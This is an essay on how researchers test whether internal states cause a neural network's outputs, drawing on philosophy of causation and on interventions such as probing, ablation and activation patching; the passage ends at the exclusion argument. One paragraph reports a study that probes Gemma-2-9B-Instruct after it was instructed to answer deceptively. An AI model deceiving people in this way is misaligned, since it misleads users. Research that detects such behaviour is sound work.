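# Testing whether an internal representation makes a difference to what a neural network does

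## Causes as difference-makers, and what can be changed inside a network

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The intermediate numbers often carry information about the input. In a language model, which predicts how a text continues, some of them differ according to whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Such an internal state is causally efficacious if the output would have been different without it. Researchers test this by changing the state while the network runs and comparing the result with an undisturbed run. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the current wave of such experiments to 2017 and 2018. The approach spread after 2020, when Vig and colleagues proposed scores for the causal importance of a network's parts. The scores draw on a theory of causation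 that goes back to David Hume.

Subject–verb agreement is a common test case. A present-tense English verb takes its number from its subject, so "The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are". *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri et al., 2022) calls "keys" the cue and the verb the target. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli et al., 2018) calls an intervening noun like "cabinet" an attractor, because its number is the opposite of the subject's. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would continue with "is". If a model reliably prefers "are", then information about the number of "keys" reaches the place where the model predicts the verb, and one can ask which internal state carries that information there.

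### Counterfactual dependence

In 1748, Hume gave two definitions of a cause and treated them as equivalent. In the first, a cause is something regularly followed by events of the same kind as the effect. In the second, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, argued that these are different claims and built his theory on the second, writing, "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference." In his view, regular succession is too weak a standard because it tends to count by-products of the real cause as causes. For example, a falling barometer regularly precedes a storm, but low air pressure produces both.

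Lewis's basic notion is causal dependence between two distinct events, *c* and *e*. The event *e* causally depends on *c* if both of these hold:

- if *c* had occurred, *e* would have occurred;
- if *c* had not occurred, *e* would not have occurred.

When both events did occur, the first condition is automatically true, so only the second needs checking. Lewis compared possible worlds to define when such a statement is true. When A is possible, "if A were so, C would be so" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. Closeness means overall similarity, which Lewis accepted is somewhat vague.

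The requirement that the events be distinct rules out some dependences that are not causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of writing "Larry", which nobody can do without writing "rr", because writing "rr" is part of writing "Larry". Lewis also ruled out reasoning backwards from an effect to its causes. To work out what would have happened if the barometer had stayed high, we keep the past as it was, imagine a small local "miracle" that holds the needle up, and let events run on from there, in which case the storm still arrives. We may not infer that the pressure must have been high too, and so no storm would have come.

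Lewis extended the idea from single events to ranges of alternatives. For example, a working barometer would give different readings at different air pressures. A claim about verb agreement has the same form with two alternatives: the model produces "are" given a plural state and "is" given a singular one. Lewis did not think that every cause passes his test for dependence, since a backup cause could produce the same effect if the actual cause were absent.

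### Interventions and structural causal models

James Woodward's account, from 2003, starts from experiments. X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a "surgical" change, one that can affect Y only by way of X. Someone who pushes the barometer's needle down by hand has intervened on the reading, and the weather does not respond. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for a value that someone has set, as opposed to one that someone has observed. For the barometer,

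$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{reading} = \text{low}) > P(\text{storm}), \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{reading} = \text{low})) = P(\text{storm}).$$

The intervention plays much the same role as Lewis's miracle, cutting X off from its usual causes and leaving everything else in place. Unlike Lewis, Woodward does not try to explain causation in non-causal terms, because the notion of a surgical change is already causal. This matters more to a metaphysician than to an experimenter, who can often establish that a change to X was surgical before knowing whether X affects Y.

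A structural causal model makes the idea exact. It consists of variables and equations, with one equation, or mechanism, for each variable that the model explains. These variables are endogenous. The exogenous variables get their values from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a gas grill as its example:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
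- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

When the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, all three endogenous variables equal 3 and the meat is well done. We intervene on the flame by replacing its equation with Flame = 1 and leaving the other equations unchanged. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level remains at 3, because setting a variable affects only the variables that depend on it.

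### The forward pass as a causal model

A network's forward pass, the computation that takes it from an input to an output, is a structural causal model already. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the example of a small network that applies three functions in turn:

$$Y = f_3(f_2(f_1(X))).$$

The input X is the exogenous variable. The function f₁ computes a first set of activations (the network's intermediate values), H₁, from X; f₂ computes a second set, H₂, from H₁; and f₃ computes the output Y from H₂. H₁, H₂ and Y are the endogenous variables, and the three functions are the mechanisms. To intervene on H₂, a researcher runs the network as far as H₂, overwrites some or all of its values, and lets f₃ compute Y from the altered set, while H₁ stays unchanged.

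A network's equations are the program it runs, not hypotheses like the equations for a grill or an economy. This is why Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls networks "complete causal graphs". A researcher can also run the same sentence through a network twice, changing a single number the second time, whereas a doctor cannot give one patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. The forward pass is deterministic, so the input and the intervention together fix the output. Randomness usually enters afterwards, when a program draws the next word from the model's probabilities.

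Nearly all current language models are transformers, and researchers intervene on several of their parts. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position. A **neuron** is one entry in such a vector of activations. The transformer computes these vectors in **layers**, each of which typically has two parts. **Attention heads** carry information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on and computes a weighted sum of information from them. A multilayer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running total at each position, called the **residual stream**, which later layers use as input.

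A **direction** is a weighted combination of neurons, so that an activation vector has a single value along it, and several directions together span a **subspace**. At the end the model computes a **logit** for every token in its vocabulary, a score that a standard formula converts into a probability. For agreement the usual measure is the **logit difference**:

$$\text{logit}(\textit{are}) - \text{logit}(\textit{is}) = \ln \frac{P(\textit{are})}{P(\textit{is})}.$$

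It is positive when the model prefers "are". A logit difference of 2 makes "are" about 7.4 times as probable as "is".

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". In four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, they searched for a single direction in the residual stream that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. While the model ran on the singular sentence, they replaced the value along that direction with the value from the plural sentence, or the reverse, and left the rest of the vector unchanged. These swaps shifted the choice of verb when made at the subject in early layers, at the words after it in middle layers, and at the last position, where the model predicts the verb, in later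 layers. Swaps along a direction learned in one language also shifted the choice of verb in other languages, and more strongly than they shifted the choice between unrelated words such as "dog" and "run".

### Decodable information and used information

An older and cheaper method leaves the network alone. A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from an activation vector *h*. A linear probe computes

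$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where *W* and *b* are the values that it learns. If a probe can tell from the vector at "cabinet" whether the subject was singular or plural, then the vector carries information about the subject's number, in a form that a linear formula can extract.

A probe's accuracy does not show that the network uses the information. In a causal model, the probe is an extra variable with an arrow into it from *h*. Its accuracy depends on that arrow, but whether the network uses the information depends on the arrow from *h* to the output. The word "keys" affects both the activation and the verb, so the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other, as with the barometer and the storm. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might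 work out the word from the ripples, but this would not show that the pond represents the word.

The layout of a transformer guarantees some cases of this. In a standard model that generates text, the vector at "keys" after the last layer is used only to predict the token that follows "keys", so it cannot affect the verb. A probe might still read "plural" from it with perfect accuracy. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such information as "leftover" from earlier processing.

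A probe can also be accurate for the wrong reason. One that seems to detect grammatical category may instead be identifying individual words, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out. A probe for number could likewise succeed by memorizing one list of words that includes "keys" and "men" and another that includes "key" and "man".

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe could decode from activations and whether those activations affected the answer. They trained a 12-layer image model to count black shapes on a grid, then copied the activations at one position from a run on one image into a run on another. In the middle layers, a probe recovered the total count poorly from the activations at the shapes' positions. Yet copying a shape's activation from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed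 the answer from 1 to 2, although that shape was present in both images. In the final layers, the probe was more than 90 percent accurate at the same positions, but copying had no effect because the answer by then depended on a separate summary position. The study used one small model and artificial images, and with three or four shapes the copying often failed to restore the full count. It is still enough to show that a network does not necessarily use information that can be decoded from its activations.

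The separation is less clean in a larger model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits an activation vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the difference between the "True" and "False" logits was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Chance would give fewer than one, so the probe did point towards features that matter, but most of its top features were not on the other list.

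Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted sets of features from the running model. Removing 16 features that appeared on both lists flipped 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown. Some of the gap between shared and probe-only features follows from the selection, since the shared features had to score well on sensitivity. The gap also narrowed, to 12 percent versus 8.5 percent, when they ranked the features on one half of the data and removed them on the other. Their evidence supports a difference of degree between what the probe reads and what the model uses.

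A network can both encode information and use it, as BERT, an earlier language model, seems to do with grammatical number. Lasri and colleagues first confirmed that BERT encodes number, then erased that information at different layers. BERT's accuracy at agreement fell in step with the loss of number information. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, counts this as strong evidence that BERT relies on that information. A probe could have suggested this hypothesis, but testing it required the erasure. Whether a network uses a state also bears on whether the state counts as a representation, since most philosophical theories require a representation to do more than carry information.

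### What full access leaves open

Researchers can read every weight and activation in a network without knowing what caused its output. Millière and Buckner argue that one could write out a whole language model as one enormous formula and still have no explanation of why it produced "are". The formula would give the output for any input and any intervention, but it would not identify which parts of the model an explanation should name.

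There are far too many candidates to test them all. A vector of 768 neurons, the size in Huang and Chang's model, has 2⁷⁶⁸ (roughly 10²³¹) subsets and infinitely many directions. The plural in "keys" might be encoded in a few neurons or along a direction that involves hundreds of them, and the attention head that carries it to the last position is also a candidate. There may also be more than one mechanism. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, observed two distinct mechanisms for agreement, depending on the structure of the sentence.

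Woodward's criterion alone rules out few candidate causes. It requires only that some intervention on X would change Y, and most neurons would change some logit if set to a large enough value. A useful claim has to specify which change in the network's internal state produces which change in the output.

The phrase "without it" needs a similar decision. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues define the effect of an internal variable *z* on a measure *m*, for an input *x*, as

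$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)),$$

where *z*₁ is the value that the variable takes naturally and *z*₂ is the value that the researcher puts in its place. The network supplies *z*₁. Nothing in the network determines *z*₂.

Whether a representation counts as making a difference can depend on the value an intervention gives it. Suppose that the logit difference equals 3*n* + 1, where *n* is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the extra 1 comes from a general bias towards "are" elsewhere in the network. After "The keys near the cabinet" the difference is 4. Setting *n* to −1, as if the subject were "key", lowers it to −2, and the model switches to "is". Setting *n* to 0, as if the subject had no number, lowers it to 1, and the model still outputs "are". The verb therefore counts as depending on the number state under the first intervention but not under the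 second, even though the second reduces the logit difference by 3.

Changing one variable in a network normally changes later ones, and their responses can hide its effect. If X raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through an intermediate variable Z, no intervention on X alone will change Y. The *Causation and Manipulability* entry distinguishes total causes from direct ones. X has no total effect on Y here, but it does change Y when a second intervention holds Z fixed. A researcher can run either experiment on a network, by letting the later layers recompute or by fixing some of them at their values from the original run.

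## Stating the counterfactual claim

To claim that a network's output would have been different without some state R, researchers need to specify what would replace R, what counts as a different output, which inputs the claim covers, and whether it concerns a single run or an average over many. Researchers who make these choices differently can study the same network and reach opposite conclusions about R.

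### The contrast

In the earlier example of a logit difference of 3*n* + 1, making the number state singular changed the verb, but making it neutral did not. These results are compatible on a contrastive account of causation, because each compares the plural state with a different alternative. Jonathan Schaffer's 2005 version, which Weber and De Bal quote, has the form "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*", where C* and E* are sets of alternatives to the actual cause and effect. In the example, the state's being plural rather than singular caused "are" rather than "is", but its being plural rather than neutral did not.

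The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake rather than leaving the shop empty-handed made her ill, but stealing it rather than paying for it did not, since she would have eaten it either way. Once the contrasts are explicit, whether the claim is true does not depend on the speaker's interests.

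*The Metaphysics of Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that some accounts specify a contrast only for the cause or only for the effect. An experiment on a network needs a contrast for each. For example, whether the subject is singular or plural can explain why the model produced "are" rather than "is", but not why it produced "are" rather than "were", since both of those verbs are plural.

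Even a claim about what would happen without R requires choosing a contrast, because an activation can only be replaced, not removed. Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, wrote that when we suppose a cause absent, we imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history", with no approximation of it left behind. This is impossible for an activation because the next layer takes a number in every position of the vector, and setting those numbers to zero still gives that layer a particular input.

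### The feature of the output

The neutral value lowered the logit difference from 4 to 1. If "are" and "is" were the only possible tokens, the probability of "are" would have fallen from 98 to 73 percent. A researcher who recorded only the model's preferred token, which is still "are", would miss the substantial effect visible in the probabilities.

Lewis faced a similar problem with his own theory, which at first considered only whether an effect would have occurred without its cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw the bottle would still have shattered, because Billy's rock was on its way. Yet only Suzy's throw caused the shattering. In 2000 Lewis replaced this kind of dependence with influence. An event *c* influences an event *e* if there is a substantial range of alterations of *c*, none too distant from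 what actually happened, such that different alterations would have led to different alterations of *e*. An event is altered if it happens at a different time, happens in a different way, or doesn't happen at all. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the neck of the bottle, it would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference.

His other example involves a major and a sergeant who both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who obey the senior officer when orders conflict. If the major had been silent, the soldiers would still have advanced on the sergeant's order. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", they would have retreated. Changing the sergeant's order would have had no effect. Similarly, a network could have two attention heads that both signal a plural subject, with later layers following the first head whenever the two disagree.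 Silencing the first head would leave the output as "are", so this test would miss that the head is a cause of the output. Making the head signal a singular subject would reveal this by changing the output to "is".

The drawback of influence is that almost everything has some. Lewis admitted that a distant planet's gravity slightly affects the path of Suzy's rock. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences when and how the forest burns, but most people would not call it a cause of the fire. Lewis answered that influence comes in degrees and that we may ignore negligible amounts. The limit on how far an alteration may go is also vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Billy's throw would have mattered a great deal if he had thrown before Suzy. For a network, this means that reporting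 an effect conveys very little without its size and the range of values that produced it.

Whether a component appears to make a difference also depends on the measure. A component that raises the logits of "are" and "is" by the same amount does not change the logit difference, even though it makes both verbs more likely compared with every other word. The logit difference is therefore a good measure for testing a claim about grammatical number, but a poor one for testing whether the model predicts a verb at all.

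### Inputs and averages

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes token causation, as in "The drought caused the famine", from type causation, as in "Drowsy driving causes crashes". The first example is about one drought, while the second is about drowsy driving in general. Similarly, one can ask whether a network's internal state made a difference when the model processed a particular sentence, or what difference it makes on average over a set of sentences.

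An average can hide a large effect. If an ablation raises the logit difference by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the mean change is zero, although the ablation affected every run. A mean fall of 1 could come from a fall of 1 on every prompt, or from a fall of 10 on a tenth of them and no change on the rest. Finlayson and colleagues found that models use different mechanisms for agreement in different sentence structures, so a component's average effect will also depend on how many sentences of each structure are in the test set.

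In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often leave out such details and then claim more than their experiments support. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method justified. For instance, researchers might patch some components, observe a change on their test prompts, and call those components "the circuit" for the behavior. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may use these by convention, without intending a causal claim.

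A complete claim about agreement might be that, on sentences with a plural subject and one singular attractor, replacing the plural state at the last position with the singular state lowers the logit difference between "are" and "is" by 6 on average and changes the preferred verb in 90 percent of cases. Another researcher could check this claim, or show that it fails for sentences with a relative clause.

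### Removal at run time and removal from training

"Without R" can also describe two different networks. In a run-time removal, a researcher overwrites R in a trained network while it runs. The weights don't change, and the later layers process the new value as they would have processed the old one. In a developmental removal, the network never learned R. Training would then have produced different weights throughout the network, and perhaps another way of choosing the verb.

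Removing a state from a trained model can have a different effect from training a model that never forms it. Taking the spark plugs out of a petrol engine stops it, but a diesel engine runs without spark plugs because it was designed to work without them. Similarly, erasing the number state could ruin a model's grammar even if a model that had never formed that state would have learned agreement by other means. Conversely, a state might do nothing in the finished model but have helped it learn something else early in training.

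Ablation and activation patching test only the claim about what happens when R is removed at run time. Like Lewis's small miracle, a run-time removal keeps the past fixed, including all of training. Editing the weights of a finished model doesn't show what would have happened if the model had never learned R, because the rest of the network still reflects the original training. Testing that would require training new models under conditions that prevent R from forming. Researchers would need several, because the random starting weights also affect what a model learns.

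### Necessity and sufficiency

Activation patching can run in two directions between a clean prompt, such as "The keys near the cabinet", and a corrupted prompt, such as "The key near the cabinet". In **noising**, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but gives one component its value from the corrupted run. If the predicted verb changes from "are" to "is", the component's clean value was necessary for "are". In **denoising**, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt but gives the component its clean value. If the predicted verb changes from "is" to "are", the clean value was sufficient for "are". Joshi and colleagues recommend running both tests, following a proposal by Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda.

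The two tests agree when a single component carries the information. They come apart when two components share the work. Suppose that two attention heads both signal the subject's number, and consider what happens when a researcher patches only the first:

| How the model uses the two heads | Noising the first head | Denoising the first head |
|---|---|---|
| It outputs "are" if either head signals a plural | Verb stays "are" | Verb changes to "are" |
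| It outputs "are" only if both heads signal a plural | Verb changes to "is" | Verb stays "is" |

A researcher would miss both heads in the first model by noising them one at a time, and both heads in the second by denoising them one at a time.

Necessity and sufficiency here depend on the rest of the run. When a head's patched value restores "are" in the corrupted run, the effect also depends on everything the two prompts share, including the words "near the cabinet" and the fact that a verb comes next. The same value might have no such effect in another sentence. A component that passes both tests also may not be the only one that would. If the number signal travels through several layers in turn, a patch at any of them could give the same result.

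Joshi and colleagues also use "sufficient" in a weaker sense. In one case study, they call an intervention on a set of components sufficient if it shifts the model's average output at all. Almost any large disturbance would meet that standard, whereas denoising succeeds only if it restores a particular answer.

### Pearl's three levels

Joshi and colleagues place necessity at the top of a hierarchy of causal questions that comes from Judea Pearl. For a number state *h*, the three levels are:

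- **Association.** Does the value of *h* predict the verb? A probe or a table of correlations can answer this.
- **Intervention.** How often does the model produce "are" when a researcher sets *h* to its singular value? In symbols, this is *P*(are | *do*(*h* = singular)).
- **Counterfactual.** The model has just produced "are" for a particular sentence. Would it have done so if *h* had been singular in that run?

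Answers at one level do not generally settle questions at the next. Suppose half the patients who take a drug recover, as do half of those who take a placebo. The drug may do nothing for anyone. Or it may save half the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. The trial's averages are the same in both cases, but a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it only in the first case.

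Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. Abduction uses what actually happened to infer the unobserved background variables, such as whether a drug helps a particular patient. Action sets the variable of interest to its new value. Prediction works out the consequences, keeping the background variables at their inferred values.

Joshi and colleagues argue that ablation and patching normally support only claims at the second level. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher replaces the activations at layer 5 with those from "The Colosseum is in" and observes the new output. In their view, the researcher has carried out the action step but lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction require. The experiment would then support a claim about the average effect of such replacements, but not the claim that this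 particular run would have ended in "Rome".

This argument does not hold for a deterministic network. The patient's background variables are hidden, but the researcher has the network's input and weights, so there is nothing to infer in the abduction step. The forward pass is the structural model that the prediction step requires. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when activation patching in a transformer coincides with a true counterfactual. It always does if the forward pass is deterministic and the researcher reruns the same prompt. On real hardware, however, rounding can differ slightly between runs, which could matter when two tokens are almost tied.

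Some of their warnings still hold despite this objection. Readers cannot learn from a published average what happened on any single prompt, although the researcher who computed it has the individual results and could report them. The researcher must still state whether later components recompute their values or stay fixed, because these are different counterfactuals. An activation can also carry more information than the concept someone attaches to it. The layer 5 activations for the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower differ in more than location, since one building is an ancient amphitheatre and the other an iron tower. The rerun shows what would have happened with the other activations, but it does not show that the information about location was responsible.

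### Random sampling

When a program draws tokens at random from a model's probabilities, a rerun still shows exactly how an ablation would have changed those probabilities. This is enough for many purposes. Lewis extended his theory to chancy events by counting *e* as dependent on *c* if the chance of *e* would have been much lower without *c*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who turns up a dial that controls the chance of an explosion can cause the explosion, even though it might have happened anyway.

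It is harder to say whether the model would still have produced the same token. Suppose the model produced token A, and an ablation then lowers the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.4. The answer depends on what one assumes about the random draw.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, keep the randomness the same in both runs. They describe sampling as a contest in which every token *w* receives its logit ℓ(*w*) plus a random number *U*(*w*), and the highest total wins:

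$$\text{token} = \arg\max_w \left[\ell(w) + U(w)\right].$$

If each *U*(*w*) comes independently from a standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, this procedure gives every token exactly its usual probability. An ablation changes the logits, and the counterfactual token is the one with the highest sum of new logit and old noise.

Since the original noise is usually unknown, the method samples noise that could have produced the observed text. At each position, it draws a total (logit plus noise) for the chosen token, draws lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtracts the original logits to get the noise. It then generates text from the altered model with that noise. These are Pearl's three steps for computing a counterfactual, with the noise as the background variable.

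Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to look for side effects of several ways of modifying a model. In one test, they edited the weights of GPT2-XL, an older language model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They then took text that the original model had generated from the first words of Wikipedia sentences and constructed what the edited model would have written with the same noise. Most of the sentences had nothing to do with the Louvre. This edit and a similar one about koalas changed the text by about 10 to 15 percent, measured by edit distance. Because the noise was shared, an edit that had no effect on the logits would have left every word in place. Fresh noise would have made the comparison much harder to interpret, since even two runs of the same unedited model would differ.

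They also generated 75 sentences that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. About 55 percent of the counterfactual versions placed the museum in Rome, while the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the founder changed from "Bernard le Gendre" in 1308 to "Pope Hadrian" in 1108. Some of these changes occur because one different word changes the context for every word the model generates after it.

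Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, takes a simpler view. To find out what a model might have produced from a different prompt, one runs it on that prompt. He treats the draw as truly random, so the fact that the model produced A from one prompt reveals nothing about what it would have drawn from another. In symbols, for an actual prompt *x* with output *y* and a different prompt *x*\*,

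$$P^*(Y^* = y^* \mid Y = y, X = x, X^* = x^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid X = x^*).$$

Beckers proves this for changes to the prompt, using the fact that each token depends on all the text before it. He leaves changes inside the model for future work, so applying his view to an ablation is an extrapolation.

The two approaches give different answers for token A. On the rerun view, A would still have appeared with probability 0.4. For shared noise, the simplest case has only two tokens, A and B. Any noise that lets A win after the ablation would also have let it win before, when its advantage was greater. The model would produce A both times with probability 0.4, and it produced A the first time with probability 0.7, so

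$$P(\text{A after} \mid \text{A before}) = \frac{0.4}{0.7} \approx 0.57.$$

With more than two tokens, 0.57 is an upper limit. The exact figure is lower if the ablation makes some other token less likely relative to A, because A could then be chosen in some cases where it previously was not.

No experiment on the probabilities can decide between these answers. With two tokens, shared noise gives A a 0.57 chance if the original run produced A and no chance if it produced B. The average is 0.7 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.4, the same as on the rerun view. Other assumptions about the noise could put the first figure anywhere from 0.14 to 0.57 without changing the probabilities before or after the ablation. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that data from interventions cannot identify the right noise model. They defend the Gumbel distribution on the grounds that it is simple and has long been used in models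 of human choice.

A real computer calculates pseudorandom numbers from a starting value, or seed, so a researcher who recorded the seed could rerun the network with the same numbers after an ablation. Beckers objects that the answer would then depend on irrelevant details of the program, such as the time of day if the program uses the clock as its seed. He also objects that shared noise favors outputs close to the original, which is unhelpful for someone looking for a small change to a prompt that would have led to a very different answer.

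For ablations, the rerun view has the awkward result that a tiny change in the logits is treated very differently from no change. Under Beckers's general rule, a variable keeps its actual value if all its direct causes keep theirs. If the logits are the direct causes of the token, an ablation that doesn't change them is certain to leave A in place. But an ablation that lowers the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.699 would require a new draw, so the chance of A would fall from 1 to 0.699. With shared noise and two tokens, it would fall only to about 0.999. Shared noise is therefore better for measuring the side effects of a small change, provided that the researcher reports the noise model as an assumption.

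## Choosing what counts as one structure

Before testing what "the plural state" does, a researcher has to decide which numbers in the network make up that state. The state could be one neuron, a whole layer, or a direction that involves hundreds of neurons. Intervening on one of these may change the verb when intervening on another does not.

### Layers, heads, neurons and directions

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and 36,864 neurons in its multilayer perceptrons. A researcher can intervene on each of these in turn. But the network's activation spaces contain infinitely many directions and subspaces, and nothing in its design singles any of them out.

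| Unit | Candidates | What an intervention can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Tens | Roughly where a computation happens | How the layer encodes the information, since it carries much else |
| Attention head | Hundreds or thousands | Which information moves between words | Which of the head's several jobs mattered |
| Neuron | Thousands or millions | The effect of the smallest built-in part | Anything spread over several neurons |
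| Group of neurons | 2ⁿ for *n* neurons | Joint effects | Which of the properties that share those neurons mattered |
| Direction | Infinite | One property spread over many neurons | Properties that need more than one dimension |
| Subspace | Infinite | Properties with several dimensions | Other properties that share the subspace |

Mueller and colleagues regard layers as a starting point for finer work. Individual neurons are a finer unit, and some have a clear role. In one image-generating network, researchers found neurons for trees and windows, and confirmed their role by switching them off or on. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Ablating such a neuron to study animal names would also disturb how the network handles the other two.

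One explanation for this is superposition. A vector of *n* neurons can represent many more than *n* properties if each property has its own direction and only a few are active at a time. Each property is then spread across many neurons, each of which also helps represent many other properties. Adding more neurons to the group doesn't solve the problem, because each new neuron also helps represent unrelated properties.

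A direction can isolate one property from this mixture, but the weights that define it are not part of the network. Researchers have to estimate them, either from labeled examples of a property they have already chosen or with a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels. An autoencoder learns its features from patterns in the activations, so a feature that is easy to interpret may still have no effect on the output, and researchers need to test it causally like any other candidate.

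A single direction can also be too small. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Along any one direction, almost every point on a circle has the same value as another point, so an intervention on that direction would treat two different days as the same. Some small networks trained to repeat a sequence use a nonlinear code, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its length gives the symbol's position. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but most researchers have looked only for linear codes.

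### The equality network

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand in which the right unit of analysis is a pair of neurons. The network compares two pairs of objects. The answer is "same" if both pairs match or neither does, and "different" if only one does. A simple algorithm would check whether each pair matches and then compare the two results.

The network takes four numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄, which are each 0 or 1 in the examples below. It has two hidden layers of four neurons each and a single output neuron. Every neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and then applies ReLU(*n*) = max(0, *n*), which turns negative numbers into 0. In the first hidden layer, two neurons compare the first pair:

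$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

At most one of these is active, and their sum, *a*, is the distance between *x*₁ and *x*₂. The neurons *h*₃ and *h*₄ do the same for *x*₃ and *x*₄, and their sum is *b*. The second hidden layer compares the two distances and also passes each of them on:

$$k_1 = \text{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad k_2 = \text{ReLU}(b - a), \qquad k_3 = a, \qquad k_4 = b.$$

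The output neuron gives these four values the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. Since *k*₁ + *k*₂ is the difference between *a* and *b* without its sign, the output is

$$y = \text{ReLU}\big(|a - b| - 0.99(a + b)\big).$$

The answer is "same" if *y* is 0 and "different" if *y* is positive. When both pairs match, *a* and *b* are 0 and so is *y*. When neither matches, the sum inside the ReLU is −1.98, so *y* is again 0. When only one pair matches, *y* is 0.01. The minus signs on the last two weights are needed because with plus signs, two mismatched pairs would make *y* 1.98 and the answer would wrongly be "different". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula of the same form for a larger version of the network.

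Suppose a researcher now ablates neurons in the first hidden layer by setting them to zero:

| Input | (*h*₁, *h*₂) | Original answer | *h*₁ set to 0 | *h*₂ set to 0 | Both set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | different | **same** | different | **same** |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | different | different | **same** | **same** |

Each neuron makes a difference on only one of the two inputs. Setting both to zero, as happens when the first pair matches, changes the answer on both. Across all 16 inputs, zeroing *h*₁ changes 4 answers, zeroing *h*₂ changes a different 4, and zeroing both changes all 8 of these answers. On the other 8 inputs, both neurons are already at zero. A researcher who tested one neuron at a time would find two causes that each matter on a quarter of the inputs, and could easily miss that together they form a single variable for whether the first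 pair matches.

The alignment map for this variable labels the pair of neurons "equal" if *h*₁ = *h*₂ and "unequal" otherwise. It should apply only to the states that some input produces, which are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The state (1, 1) also fits the formula for "equal", but if a researcher forced the neurons into it while the second pair matched, *y* would be 0.02 and the answer would be "different". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving their map undefined for any state that no input produces.

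A trained network is unlikely to be organized so neatly. An earlier study of a network trained on the same task found no groups of neurons that played the roles in the algorithm. The researchers found variables that played those roles when they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer and swapped states between inputs along the new axes.

### The exclusion argument

The exact values of *h*₁ and *h*₂, together with the rest of the network, already determine the answer, so the more abstract fact that the two values are unequal seems to make no further difference. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made an argument of this form about minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes it as the leading objection to nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them.

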